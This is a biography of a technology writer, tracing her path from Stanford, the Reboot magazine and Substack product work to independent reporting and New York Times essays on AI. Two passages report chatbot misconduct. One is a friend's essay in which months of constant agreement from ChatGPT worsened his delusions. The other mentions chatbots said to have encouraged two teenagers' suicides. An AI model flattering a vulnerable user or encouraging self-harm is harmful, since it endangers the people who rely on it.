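# Jasmine Sun: a professional biography of a writer on AI and Silicon Valley

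## Stanford, Reboot and four years at Substack (to the end of 2024)

Jasmine Sun is an American writer on artificial intelligence and the culture of Silicon Valley. New York Times Opinion announced her as a staff writer on AI on 17 November 2026, after almost two years of writing independently for her own newsletter, jasmi.news, and for national publications. Before that she worked in the technology industry at Substack, whose platform lets writers publish newsletters and sell subscriptions to them.

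### Stanford and the first policy jobs

Sun comes from just outside Seattle and entered Stanford University in 2017. As a freshman with no major yet, she listed "tech governance" first among her interests in her *ESP Biography*, written for a programme in which Stanford students teach classes. She had written since childhood, mostly fiction, until competitive debate in high school turned her toward nonfiction. In Charles Yang's 2026 interview *In Conversation with Jasmine Sun*, she explained that people might read an op-ed about their own school and change something. She had also wanted to be a professor, but dropped the idea when she realised how few people read most academic work. At Stanford she wrote an opinion column for the student paper and posted the pieces on Twitter, where working journalists sometimes replied.

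Sun's degree is in sociology, but her jobs around that time were more technical and corporate. By her fourth year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Jasmine Sun*, she had led curricula and teaching for several Stanford computer-science courses in civic technology, meaning software for government and public life. She had also worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and at One Concern, a start-up that models damage from natural disasters. She was then a research intern at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. She entered Stanford in 2017, so this was probably around 2020–21. On her newsletter's about page, Sun lists Schmidt Futures as AI policy work, along with Mozilla (in 2024) and the International Climate Development Institute in Taipei. She doesn't date the Taipei job or explain what the AI policy work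 there involved.

Sun was on a study-abroad term at Oxford when the Covid pandemic began and the university sent everyone home. She took one quarter of classes over Zoom and then stopped. In a 2025 podcast interview that she republished as *notes on notes (ft. me)*, she said she decided about six months later that she probably wouldn't go back. But she finished her degree in June 2022, when she already had a full-time job and a magazine.

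### Reboot and Kernel

The magazine grew out of Reboot, which Sun and another undergraduate, Jessica Dai, started in 2020. Dai, who later went to Berkeley for a doctorate in computer science, recalls in Reboot's profile of her that she cofounded it "before we even knew Reboot was going to be a thing". Debates about technology that year were mostly about Facebook and democracy, or about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. Sun described the motive in *By And For Technologists*, a talk she gave at a magazine launch in July 2025 and released on The Reboot Podcast. She and Dai wanted a position between refusing technology and hyping it, and they wanted to think through the hard questions with other people early in their careers.

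Reboot has always been partly a publication and partly a club. It sends a weekly newsletter of essays and interviews by members, and it has run reading groups, meetups and live conversations with authors who write about technology. Much of the early community life happened on a Discord server, a private group chat. When the civic-technology project New_ Public interviewed Dai in 2021 for *Are we forming online communities or self-segregating?*, she said contributors were nominally just people on the same Discord, but in practice they had spent time reading and learning together.

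Reboot had a volunteer staff. In *State of Play* (2022), Sun introduced a leadership team of seven, split between the magazine, the newsletter, events and a student fellowship that came out of a reader survey. She was director, and by that summer she was spending most of her Reboot hours on strategy, fundraising and paperwork.

Reboot is a fiscally sponsored nonprofit, which means that it operates under an existing charity's legal status. Its about page lists grants from Omidyar Network (a philanthropic investment organisation), the Ford Foundation, Emergent Ventures and a few smaller funders. In the notes to his 2026 interview, *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, Jackson Dahl recounts that older journalists had told Sun the profession was doomed. Then, he says, a house full of Thiel Fellows in Cancún, young people whom the investor Peter Thiel's foundation pays to skip or leave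 college, persuaded her that she could be a writer and introduced her to her first funders. In *State of Play*, she nonetheless joked that Thiel had given up "shilling startup gospel" and was funding anti-woke film festivals.

Kernel, Reboot's print magazine, first appeared in September 2021. Dai told New_ Public that print allowed more depth than a 1,500-word newsletter and let the pieces respond to one another. Reboot's launch notice described a three-part issue on the past, present and future, organized around the question "where do we begin?" Jasmine Wang was editor-in-chief and Emily Liu managing editor. Sales of printed copies, at $30 each with shipping, were the main source of money. The second issue followed in autumn 2022, with sold-out launch parties in San Francisco and New York.

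Reboot tightened this loose arrangement in July 2023 by setting up an eight-person editorial board that included Sun and Dai. A year later, in *Join the Reboot Editorial Board!* (2024), Sun set out the terms for new members. Each editor had to take at least one project (an essay, a story, a podcast, an event) from idea to distribution every three months, and editors also edited each other's work. They received $750 a quarter, or $1,000 for two or more projects, which Sun acknowledged was a thank-you rather than a fair wage. Kernel's creative director, who was paid $1,500 for the year, hired the designers and illustrators, laid out the pages from templates, and worked with the managing editor to get files to the printer on time.

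Sources disagree on how often Kernel comes out. Reboot's about page, written after the board was created, calls the magazine biannual, as did Nick Catucci in *My Internet* when he interviewed Sun in September 2024. Yang, in 2026, calls it annual. The publication dates fit Yang's description better. The first issue came out in September 2021, the second about a year later, the third and fourth by July 2024, and the fifth in July 2025. "Biannual" seems to have been the label used in 2023 and 2024, and perhaps the ambition. But the working schedule was annual by July 2024 at the latest, when Reboot was advertising for a creative director to serve twelve months and produce one issue.

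### The argument with Andreessen

Sun's contribution to the first Kernel was a manifesto, "Take Back the Future!", which she subtitled the progressive case for techno-optimism. She wrote it alone, on a retreat in the North Carolina mountains, and directed much of it at her own side. Extreme pessimism, she wrote, "absolves technologists of using their skills for good", a line Buteau includes in a compilation of quotations from her work. She wrote that it also excuses the left from using technology's speed and scale to give people power. She complained that among the older techno-utopians, a small, uniform elite built things first and left the social questions to policymakers, who arrived decades late. She liked projects whose creators started from social and political conditions and only then asked what technology could do.

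Two years later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was much more famous, used the word in the title of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. The manifesto has fifteen parts and about 5,200 words, and Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". Andreessen claimed that technology is the solution to environmental degradation, and that AI is a "philosopher's stone" able to cure illnesses and stop pandemics. He scoffed at the idea that technology takes jobs or harms the environment. The enemies he named included sustainability, tech ethics, social responsibility and "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting a platform's users from harm.

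Sun answered the following week in *On Techno-Optimism (Contra Andreessen)*. She wrote that she had been reluctant to engage because Andreessen's piece read like a stump speech. She changed her mind because she took its popularity as a sign that part of Silicon Valley had turned openly hostile to democracy and the public interest. She first concedes that many technologies have sped up human progress and will continue to do so, and that many progressives underrate this. She then writes that "optimism is an action, not a belief", a sentence Reboot still prints among its beliefs.

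She calls technology "a dead object" and argues that faith in it is dogma. She recommends faith in people instead, in the ability of engineers, researchers, advocates and ordinary citizens to build tools that improve their shared lives. If technology brought progress by itself, the main task would be to clear the way, and anyone who objected would be an obstacle. Because she thinks progress depends on what people choose to build, she treats objections as part of the building. She concludes that engaging with critique is the only way anyone has ever got anything done, and that aligning technology with social and environmental aims is possible and is the harder, nobler job.

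The piece is short and leaves much of Andreessen's argument unchallenged. Sun doesn't dispute what he says about markets or growth, and she asserts that these aims can fit together without working through a case where they conflict. "Action" doesn't quite separate the two writers either, because Andreessen also favors it. His best-known earlier essay is titled "It's Time to Build", a slogan that Reboot's about page makes fun of. They mainly disagree over who gets a say in what the builders build, and on that question both Sun's position and Andreessen's list of enemies are clear. Even sympathetic readers found "techno-optimism" hard to define. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto, but in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he redefined the term because Andreessen's version wasn't quite what he meant.

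Andreessen had posted his manifesto on Substack, where Sun worked, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was an investor in the company. She published her reply anyway, in a newsletter on the same platform.

Reboot eventually gave up the term "techno-optimism" but kept the argument behind it. In the July 2025 talk, Sun said Reboot had "waged a noble battle" for the term against a firm with far more money and more Twitter followers, and that the editors had tired of explaining which kind of techno-optimism they meant. Reboot now describes itself as a publication by and for technologists. Sun defines a technologist as anyone who exercises agency to shape technology toward their own goals, including hobbyists and artists as well as engineers.

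### Substack

Sun joined Substack in 2021, when it had fewer than thirty employees. Writers can publish there for free, charge subscribers or, as many do, mix the two. Substack keeps 10 percent of what subscribers pay, so it takes nothing from a free newsletter, however many readers it has. The company carried no advertising in Sun's time there. Its cofounder Chris Best had pitched this model to Michigan Public (2020) as an escape from social media, where everyone was "chasing engagement".

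The 10 percent cut is also the standard complaint about Substack. Rivals such as Ghost and Beehiiv instead charge a monthly fee that rises with the size of the mailing list. The blog post *After leaving Substack, writers are making more money elsewhere* quotes Alexander Lee of Digiday, who found that writers who had left in early 2024 were keeping a larger share of their revenue a year later, although some of their lists had stopped growing.

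Sun started at Substack in writer development, though her about page sums up the job as four years of product work. She coached new writers, wrote the company's first playbooks on how to succeed, and did some copywriting and user interviews. In the first half of 2022 she moved into product research, talking to writers and readers and writing up what she learned. She then became a product manager, the person who decides what a software feature should do and guides its development. By September 2024 she led the core product team, which covered the app, chat, podcasts, video and publishing tools.

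When Sun joined Substack, it was, in her words, "like email, Stripe, and a website duct-taped together" (Stripe is a payments company). It had no app or video. Writers who wanted their readers to talk to each other often had to host the conversation elsewhere. Reboot used Discord, as did the technology journalist Casey Newton. In a Nieman Lab article about his first year on Substack, Newton admitted that he had invested too little in his Discord server, even though readers regularly sent him tips and useful pushback. Substack's first community features, which Sun helped build, brought some of that conversation onto the platform. She also worked on publishing tools for advanced users and on the podcast and video tools.

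Many writers disliked where this was heading, and Notes, a Twitter-like feed of short posts inside Substack, annoyed them most. Sun defended it. Best had told her in her 2020 job interview that he wanted social media to be part of the product, and she says she wouldn't have joined a company that meant to remain an email tool. Her objection to Twitter was that it makes more money when posts get more views, and extreme statements get more views. She thought a network that made money another way could rank posts differently.

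In Sun's example, one user "restacks" an essay, meaning she shares it with her own followers, and a follower reads it and subscribes to its author. Substack treated this as a very strong signal in favour of both the author, who had gained a subscriber, and the user who restacked, who had shown herself a good curator. Notes that led people to long pieces therefore did well. On most other networks, posts with links reach fewer people. That was the second reason for building Notes, because a newsletter writer who relies on Twitter or LinkedIn to find readers depends on companies that would rather keep those readers on their own sites. By the time Sun left, Notes was bringing in as many new subscriptions as Recommendations, the feature through which newsletters suggest one another to new subscribers. Sun added that she could speak only for how the ranking worked while she was there.

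She concluded from this that Substack would never choose short-term views over writers' income. That seems right for writers as a group, but less obviously right for any one of them. Substack's cut is the same whoever gets the subscription, so a feed that sent most new readers to a few favourites could suit the company well. Some writers say that something like this happens. The blog post *To maintain their independence, publishers are fleeing Substack* quotes Emma Roth's reporting for The Verge, in which the sportswriter Sean Highkin credits much of his early growth to a big push from Substack and concludes that the network does little for writers the company doesn't feature. The incentive to win subscribers is better than Twitter's, but an outrageous essay can win them too.

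Notes was full of posts on how to get your first thousand subscribers, and many writers assumed that Substack was boosting these posts to promote itself. According to Sun, her team found them annoying and had tried to demote them, but they spread because writers who said they hated them kept clicking. She admits that she sometimes clicked too. "A lot of technology is a mirror," she concluded, and people who dislike the reflection blame the company. But a team that can demote a kind of post does more than reflect what users want. Sun gets to roughly this point herself when she asks how a product might serve people's long-term wishes over their momentary ones.

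She was less guarded about a finding from Substack's internal research that people who already paid for one newsletter were more likely to pay for another. She took this as evidence against "subscription fatigue", but it may only show that keen readers are more likely to pay for newsletters in general.

### What the job did to her writing

Sun later said that she had gone into Substack as an "undercover sociologist". In July 2022, a few months into the research role, she published *audience of one*, in which she wrote, "I think working a lot has made me a worse writer." About 90 percent of the words she read and wrote each week were in emails, strategy documents, research reports and documentation, meant for busy people to absorb quickly. Her sentences had got tighter and duller, and she compared them to a protein bar.

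When an intern proposed a research project, Sun told him it was intellectually interesting and asked what the business case was, then hated herself a bit for asking. At Reboot she could no longer separate how good an essay was from how many subscriptions it brought in. She reasoned that anyone who cares about impact needs an audience, but that someone who thinks about the audience all the time ends up writing for its approval. Her remedy was to read more novels, watch more films and do some writing with no purpose, though she had dismissed art since high school as less serious than politics. In the same post she said, a little sheepishly, that she really liked her corporate job.

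By 2024 Sun was trying to publish something every month and had joined a couple of writing groups in San Francisco, where she had moved in 2022. Her complaint now was that her job as a product manager left her too little time and attention for essays. She could write marketing copy in a spare half hour, but an essay needed whole days and an idle mind.

In September 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone*, a policy paper that the AI Now Institute credits to Nik Marda, Sun and Mark Surman. *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), Mozilla's post announcing the paper, defines "Public AI" as a range of projects that promote public goods, public use and a public orientation at every step of developing and deploying AI. Tech Brew (2024) described it more concretely as wider access to AI for nonprofits, governments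 and companies with socially beneficial goals, to complement the commercial market. Like the 2021 manifesto, the paper responds to a complaint about who controls technology by proposing to build an alternative.

She made little use of AI at that point. She told Catucci the same month that she mostly used ChatGPT to look up synonyms and make funny pictures for friends. She thought artists could make real art with AI, but she called the training of commercial image generators on copyrighted work "non-consensual" and "extractive". She wanted a universal right to opt out, along with smaller models trained on data that artists had agreed to share. She found most technology criticism too excited, too cynical or wrong about how the tools worked. She wanted "a Pitchfork for software", after the music-review site, and invited readers to pitch it to Reboot.

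She barely managed to write any of it herself. She remembers only one productive stretch in 2024, a two-week trip to China, when she was away from the office long enough to stop thinking about it. She began writing full time in January 2025.

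## Going independent and turning to AI (2025)

### A one-year trial

When Sun left Substack, she told her manager that she really wanted to be a writer. She told Yang that she had no job, freelance work or new money lined up. She had enough savings for a year and figured she could go back to being a product manager if writing didn't work out. Dahl calls the move a one-year trial with exit criteria. Sun took a large pay cut, but she thought money was easier to build up later than attention or a reputation.

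She had kept a personal newsletter on Substack since 2018, when she was an undergraduate writing for about ten friends. In *China vs. Silicon Valley*, an autumn 2025 podcast interview with Grace Shao, she said she would have liked to be a technology journalist in 2020, but newsrooms were laying people off. The usual way into the field was a small beat at a local paper for perhaps $40,000 a year. At Substack she had watched people make a living from newsletters, and she wanted to try it.

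She launched the project on 3 January 2025. In a Bluesky post, Sun called it an "anthropology of disruption" and said she would look at what happens when new technology meets established communities and institutions. In *research questions* (Sun, 2025), she sorted her topics under four headings: new cities, privacy, the politics of technological progress under Trump, and AI adaptation. Under new cities, she asked whether Singapore is an urbanist paradise or a "technofascist dystopia", and under privacy, whether she should tell her secrets to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Under AI adaptation, she asked who was adopting AI fastest outside Silicon Valley, whether safety could win out over the incentives of an arms race, and "Seriously, what do we do about jobs?"

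Sun found paid work quickly. Business Insider published a reported piece of hers on 20 January, and within three months of quitting she had more projects than she could keep up with. Strangers who had read her post about leaving Substack offered to talk or sent her links to grants. She rarely had to pitch editors cold, because they had already seen her newsletter.

Sun now tells people that quitting a job to write is much easier than it looks. It probably was for her, but she had savings, a profession she could return to, four years' experience of how newsletters grow, and contacts she had made through Reboot.

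### Watching before judging

Sun used to write a lot of opinion pieces and "hot takes". She told Yang that the anthropological approach meant switching off that part of her brain and instead eavesdropping, writing down details and asking questions without immediately forcing everything into a story.

Sun borrows the idea of "thick description" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. She credits him with coining the phrase, but he took it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only the movement of an eyelid, which is the same as in a twitch. A thick description explains what the wink means to the people involved, who may be sharing a secret or making fun of someone else's wink. Sun thinks outsiders in Silicon Valley tend to stop at "Wow, that's crazy". She considers that a decent start, but wants to know why people do the crazy thing and what it means to them.

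Her other model is the critic Susan Sontag, from whom she takes the rule that a critic should explain before evaluating. Sontag's views on interpretation are somewhat at odds with Geertz's. Sontag's *Against Interpretation*, which Sun has reread many times, attacks critics who look for hidden meaning in a work of art, while Geertz thought all anthropology was interpretation. Sun wants the close attention Sontag asked for, but she sounds more like Geertz when she talks about looking for "the deeper meaning".

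Sun interviews AI researchers and listens in at San Francisco house parties. A newsletter essay takes her roughly 20 to 60 hours. She pitches editors questions she can't yet answer, and does about 25 interviews before she forms a strong opinion. She tells each source that she isn't fishing for a quote. She moves between statistics and individual cases. After seeing a chart of how many Chinese AI graduates move to the United States, for example, she might look for some of them and ask why they went.

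Her New York Times report on peptides, online by 3 January 2026 and in print the next day, is a good example of the method. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some, including the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. In the report, *‘Chinese Peptides’ Are the Latest Biohacking Trend in the Tech World*, Sun (2026) wrote about technology workers who inject peptides the FDA has not approved.

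After a Fourth of July party in San Francisco, the podcaster Jayden Clark joked in a post that "the elites all have a chinese peptide dealer", and "Chinese peptides" became a meme. Sun had no particular interest in peptides, but she noticed that people were actually injecting them. They bought vials of powder marked "for research use only", directly from Chinese factories or through American resellers, and mixed it with sterile water. According to US customs data, imports of hormone and peptide compounds from China doubled to $328 million in the first three quarters of 2025, though that figure includes supplies for pharmacies. In December Sun went to a "peptide rave", which she described in ChinaTalk's *Chinese Peptides* as a party "with a high school chemistry lab beforehand".

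Anelya Grant, who cofounded an AI billing start-up, took five peptides on top of small doses of a weight-loss drug. She paid a Czech laboratory $250 to test their purity. She had no background in biology and relied mostly on word of mouth, Reddit, podcasts and ChatGPT. Brooke Bowman, who runs an annual gathering called Vibecamp, accidentally doubled her dose of retatrutide, a weight-loss drug still in trials. She became malnourished and her hair started falling out, but she planned to keep taking it. Several founders compared their openness to untested drugs with the risks they took in business.

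Sun concluded that the injections were part of a "frontier ethic". The users trusted themselves and their community more than the FDA, and were proud of taking high-variance bets. She told Yang that they "weren't uninformed" about the health risks. That seems too generous, because users could know there were risks but nobody could have told them how large they were. Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, points out in Sun's own article that most of these peptides lack randomised, placebo-controlled trials.

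The frontier ethic also explains the founders better than it explains the market. One San Francisco supplier told Sun that his average customer was "closer to a Starbucks barista", and many buyers may have just wanted a cheaper drug. Until fairly recently, prescription weight-loss drugs could cost more than $1,000 a month, and the research-use versions cost a fifth of that.

Topol called the practice "unfounded and reckless". In *We’re All One Crisis Away From Taking Unlicensed Research Peptides*, Van Nostrand agrees in some cases, but she objects to an assumption she hears in that phrase and in similar coverage elsewhere, that deferring to the medical establishment is always safe. Sun's view was closer to Van Nostrand's than the Times piece might suggest. Sun told Yang that she had come to see some value in grey markets because they allow limited experimentation without regulators approving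 untested drugs for everyone. In the Times piece, an anonymous founder makes roughly this argument, and Sun doesn't endorse it.

### How AI took over

Explaining her turn to AI, Sun told Shao that she had loved her job at Substack but could sense how much was changing, especially in AI, and needed "all of my hours in a week" to follow it.

In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Sun gave a reason for studying the people in AI as well as the models. Very few people build the most advanced systems, she said, so their personal beliefs can affect what they build and whom they sell it to. Her example was DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Investors kept turning it down in its early days, when it was running out of money and had no business plan. Then Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed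 it because he believed human-level AI was possible.

It's a good example, but it comes from a time when hardly anyone else was trying. Sun also told Qureshi that many AI researchers now justify their work by saying a competitor will build the technology if they don't. If they're right, competition affects whether the technology gets built more than anyone's beliefs do.

The January piece for Business Insider was already about AI workers and the fear of Chinese spies among them, which Sun called "an own-goal" when she summarised the piece on Bluesky. Chinese scientists wanted to work in Silicon Valley, she wrote, but suspicion was pushing them out. Some were avoiding AI jobs and events, and others were returning to China, by choice or not. Many said they had come for freedoms that China didn't offer and now faced similar pressure in the United States. Sun accepted that foreign surveillance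 was a real risk, but wanted the country to deal with it without driving away the researchers it depended on.

On 7 February she argued in a post that "we'll need a new personal ethic for living alongside AI". That puts at least some of the responsibility on the people who use AI, as well as on the companies that make it. Her view had been simpler ten weeks earlier, when she posted that she didn't want her chatbot to have a "personality".

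Next she went back to Stanford for a March report in the San Francisco Standard, and found that building technology for the military had become fashionable there. When she was a student, campus activists had protested against Palantir, a data company that works for the military and immigration authorities. Students still saw Palantir as "the evil guys" when Divya Ganesan arrived in 2021. Now a senior, Ganesan told Sun that her "most effective and moral friends" worked there. She had cofounded a group for women in national security, which had more than 150 members. Stanford's first career fair for defence technology had drawn 300 students.

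Students gave Sun several reasons, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise of China. Big technology companies were also hiring fewer graduates, and venture capital was pouring into defence. In *More Stanford grads are finding jobs and purpose in defense tech*, Sun told McCarty Carino (2025) that one student didn't want a military job but had no other offers. The article used Crunchbase data to put venture investment in defence start-ups at $3 billion in 2024, ten times the 2019 figure. McCarty Carino cites a figure of about $9 billion from PitchBook, another data company, so the total seems to depend heavily on which companies one counts.

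Sun was careful not to overstate the change, telling McCarty Carino that cultural trends are hard to quantify and that the enthusiasts weren't a majority. The reaction on campus suggests she was right. *In Defense of Defense Tech*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, took the hostile response to her article as proof that student attitudes to defence work hadn't improved.

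In June she published an interview with an anonymous start-up founder to understand, and complicate, the idea of a "tech right". He had supported Trump in 2024 and now regretted it. The founder said he had been excited by talk of burning everything to the ground, until "you start to realize what 'burn it to the ground' means". His change of mind shows that support for Trump in the industry wasn't fixed, though one interview can't establish how common such regrets were.

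In mid-August Sun spent about a week and a half travelling from Hong Kong to Shanghai with friends who also write about technology. Her essay about the trip, *america against china against america*, runs to about 7,000 words. Its title draws on *America Against America*, a book by Wang Huning, a political theorist who toured the United States in 1988 and is now one of China's top leaders. Sun reports that Chinese AI workers were in high spirits and that American export controls had only made them more determined. A researcher in Shenzhen joked that he worked "007", midnight to midnight, seven days a week. When the group asked him about AI safety, he answered, "We don't think about risks at all." He still thought a top American laboratory was the best place to work.

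In Shanghai, Sun visited an office park where the city and district governments pay for start-ups' premises, training data and computing power. Many of the founders had studied in the United States and worked in Silicon Valley, so the visit showed her the other side of her January subject. Some had gone home for a business opportunity, and others to be near family or for the safety and convenience of Chinese cities. She cites a 2023 government report in which 54 percent of returnees named daily convenience as a reason and 17 percent named the immigration climate abroad. The government has an interest in the answer, and the figures predate Trump's second term, but they suggest that hostility in America was only one reason people returned, and perhaps not the main one.

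Sun came away thinking the United States needed a more competent government, better incentives for socially useful research, and improvements people could see in their daily lives. She and a friend imagined a public dashboard showing how San Francisco was doing on homelessness each quarter. She wasn't tempted to move to China, because her values and her livelihood depend on free speech.

She admits the trip was short and that she'll regret some of her generalisations. She can't read Chinese. The group had picked Hangzhou because DeepSeek and Alibaba are based there, then skipped the technology and spent their time at the lake and in a spa. When Sun appeared on the China podcast Sinica, the host disclosed that he had introduced her to people at Tencent, a Chinese technology giant he consults for. Sun still treated Tencent's lavish showroom with some suspicion, and noted that the company's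 billions in donations had followed a government crackdown.

One of her broader claims is that Chinese engineers are practical and not very ideological, because in a one-party state the politics "have already been decided". That may be true, but the engineers may also prefer not to discuss politics with a visiting American writer, and a trip of a week and a half is too short to tell.

In October Reboot published *Surviving AI Psychosis*, an essay by Sun's friend Anthony Tan that she edited and introduced. "AI psychosis" is a popular, non-medical term for losing touch with reality after heavy chatbot use. Tan describes how he began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024 and came to believe that together they would work out how to align AI with human values. By December Tan, who had written his master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, was in a psychiatric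 ward, convinced that a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill another patient.

Tan doesn't blame ChatGPT alone. He hadn't slept for days, had exams coming up, had taken cannabis and had been through a milder breakdown before. He argues that months of constant agreement from the chatbot weakened his grip on reality and made the episode much worse. AI companies already scan chats for other dangers, so he wants them to look for signs of delusion too, and to interrupt the conversation when they find them. In Sun's summary, chatbot use is "rarely the only trigger" but probably makes things worse. Tan's account can't show how he would have fared without ChatGPT, but many of his delusions came from subjects he had been discussing with it.

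By then, Sun told Shao, she mostly covered technology from a cultural perspective, and "these days that's a lot of AI stuff".

### Money and the "no camp" claim

Sun publishes an essay on jasmi.news about every two weeks and charges $10 a month or $70 a year for a paid subscription. Paying readers get how-to guides, gift links to her articles, event invitations and faster email replies. After Substack's 10 percent cut, a thousand annual subscribers would bring in $63,000 before card fees. She has also done freelance work and received a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen that had already supported Reboot. On her about page, she thanks a smaller backer called (m)otherboard and, for 2026, Omidyar Network's journalism residency. She gives no amounts there, but says that individual subscribers keep the project going.

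On the same page, she says she doesn't belong to any "camp", such as AI critics, effective altruists (whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and who often worry about AI catastrophe) or "pro-tech". She prefers to "talk to everyone then make up my mind by myself".

Her first year mostly supports this. Critics of the industry could use much of Tan's essay, and people who want America to build faster could quote her on China. She let students explain why they wanted to work on weapons and also quoted a retired Stanford computer scientist who thought the industry cared only about profit.

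But she isn't neutral and doesn't claim to be. She told Qureshi that she probably wouldn't build a technology if she thought it would very likely displace millions of jobs and had perhaps a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. She also found it "quite worrying" that some influential people in AI don't mind whether humans stay in control. Many effective altruists and AI critics would agree with her on both points.

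Her closest tie is to the San Francisco technology world, which isn't on her list. Tan was her friend before she edited him. Yang, whose interview is one of the best sources on her method, had put her up in Washington when she went to meet AI policy people, and he was also on the China trip. Dahl counts this closeness as a strength, because people who trust her will explain their side instead of waiting for an attack. It also means that she could lose friends as well as sources over a harsh article.

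## Writing on AI for a national readership (January to October 2026)

### Claude Code

By the start of 2026 Sun used ChatGPT every day but thought of it as an adviser, not as something that could replace her work. She changed her mind in January, after a week with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which takes instructions in plain English, then writes and runs software on the user's computer.

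Sun had put off trying Claude Code because she couldn't think of anything to build. Programmers, she wrote in *claude code psychosis* (Sun, 2026), learn to automate any task they've done three times, while everyone else keeps copying and pasting. Her first task was to join three PDFs for a grant application. It took about half an hour, including ten minutes working out how to switch to a better model. A few days later she noticed how often she transcribed audio and video, so she asked Claude for a tool that would do it from a YouTube link. After a few exchanges she had a working web app, which she restyled to look like Windows XP.

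Sun wrote that people could still see a chatbot as "fancy autocomplete", but not a program that breaks a vague request into steps and carries them out. She also began to feel the importance of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. She had given Claude control of her computer and had stopped reading its requests for permission because she couldn't understand them. A friend asked whether Claude could have done part of her old job, running experiments to get more people to install the Substack app. She said not yet, but probably in a year.

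Meanwhile she got less done. She had Claude find the texts she had forgotten to answer, then realised that she hadn't wanted to answer them. The hard part of her job was finding a new way to frame an idea, and more software didn't help with that. One writer's week isn't much evidence about productivity, and she spent some of it choosing fonts. But she kept the distinction between software and other work, and in the spring she used it to argue against the most extreme predictions about jobs.

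### AI populism

In February Sun went to Washington for the start of Omidyar Network's journalism residency and spent five days in meetings about AI policy. People there talked about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, more than anything else. Opponents had put more than 60 bills before Virginia's legislature, and six states had introduced moratoriums on construction. In *my week with the AI populists*, Sun summed up the fight as "all the money" on one side and "all the people" on the other.

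Sun hadn't been inclined to feel bad about data centres, which are as old as the internet. Then she spent a morning with the photojournalist Stephen Voss driving around Loudoun County, Virginia, which has roughly one data centre for every two square miles. The buildings stood over backyards, sports fields and schools, and she could hear them whirring and beeping. At a 300-year-old cemetery on a former slave plantation, data centres rose on three sides of the graves. She still opposed a blanket ban and thought critics had greatly exaggerated how much water data centres use, but she understood why people disliked them.

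Child safety was the other subject that united people. Sun described two teenagers' suicides, which she said their chatbots had encouraged, and counted at least ten states that had introduced or passed limits on "companion" chatbots for minors. She thought San Francisco had a blind spot here because the internet had improved the lives of people who work in technology. Most users have a different experience. Product managers learn a rule of thumb that 1 percent of a platform's users do most of the posting and 90 percent only look.

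On 14 April, in *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026), Sun defined these opponents more fully, as AI populists who see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In her account, they don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or whether Waymo's driverless taxis are safer than human drivers, because they object to who is changing society and how. In the few days before the essay appeared, a man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two others had shot at his door. In Indiana someone had fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data centre. Sun condemned the violence and expected more of it.

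She added that politicians were using AI to justify things they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders could cite it to support a billionaire tax, and the Pentagon could cite it to seek more control over private companies. She drew her account of the deeper cause from Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap*, which argues from centuries of examples that people judge a technology by its effect on their incomes. Weavers fought the power loom because it took their work, whereas the telescope put few people out of a job. Sun concluded that only a "grand bargain" sharing out the gains from AI could settle the conflict peacefully, though she admitted in a footnote that she didn't know what the bargain would contain.

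Her opening example only partly fits the definition. The man who attacked Altman's home had joined a Discord server for Pause AI, a campaign to halt development, and had written about AI as a threat to human survival. He was angry at an elite, calling AI executives sociopaths, but he also seems to have feared the technology. The Substack writer precariatmusings, in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, objected on different grounds, doubting that most people were forming a new worldview about AI, and by August Sun had come close to agreeing.

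### The permanent underclass

Sun's largest piece of the year began as a private project. She interviewed researchers at the leading AI laboratories, some friends and some strangers, for an hour each and off the record, about what they expected AI to do to the world. She asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think about AI much. She told Qureshi that almost everyone said they had no idea.

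The New York Times published the result on 30 April as a 4,600-word guest essay, "Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass". Sun wrote in a follow-up on her newsletter, *notes on AI, labor, and China*, that the essay took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists, policy experts and policymakers. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, she told the political scientist Rory Truex that it had taken perhaps 250 hours and produced 350 pages of notes.

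The phrase "permanent underclass" describes a future in which machines do everything people can do, better and for less money. Workers can then no longer sell their labour. People who already own capital can rent machine labour and grow richer, while everyone else stays in the class they were already in. Sun, quoted in City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, describes the belief that people have only "a limited window of time to build wealth" before this happens.

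Sun doesn't hold this belief, and she doesn't think most of Silicon Valley literally does either. The essay's headline is therefore rather stronger than its finding, which is that most people she knows in the industry "think the median person is screwed", at least for the next few years, and have no plan for it. Libertarians and leftists told her much the same thing. Most of the economists and AI experts didn't expect the extreme scenario. She thought the belief mattered anyway because it shows how much harm AI companies will tolerate on the way to human-level AI. She also argued that a society chooses through its policies whether to have an underclass, so it could start planning support for workers now.

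She also took the joke seriously because people were acting on it. Young workers told her they had sought jobs at AI labs to escape the underclass. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley said that half her cohort had decided to graduate early to join an AI lab. Before the essay came out, Sun had told The New Yorker, in a remark Moneywise repeats, that some tech workers couldn't find "even a normal salary" while others were earning more than anyone in the industry had before.

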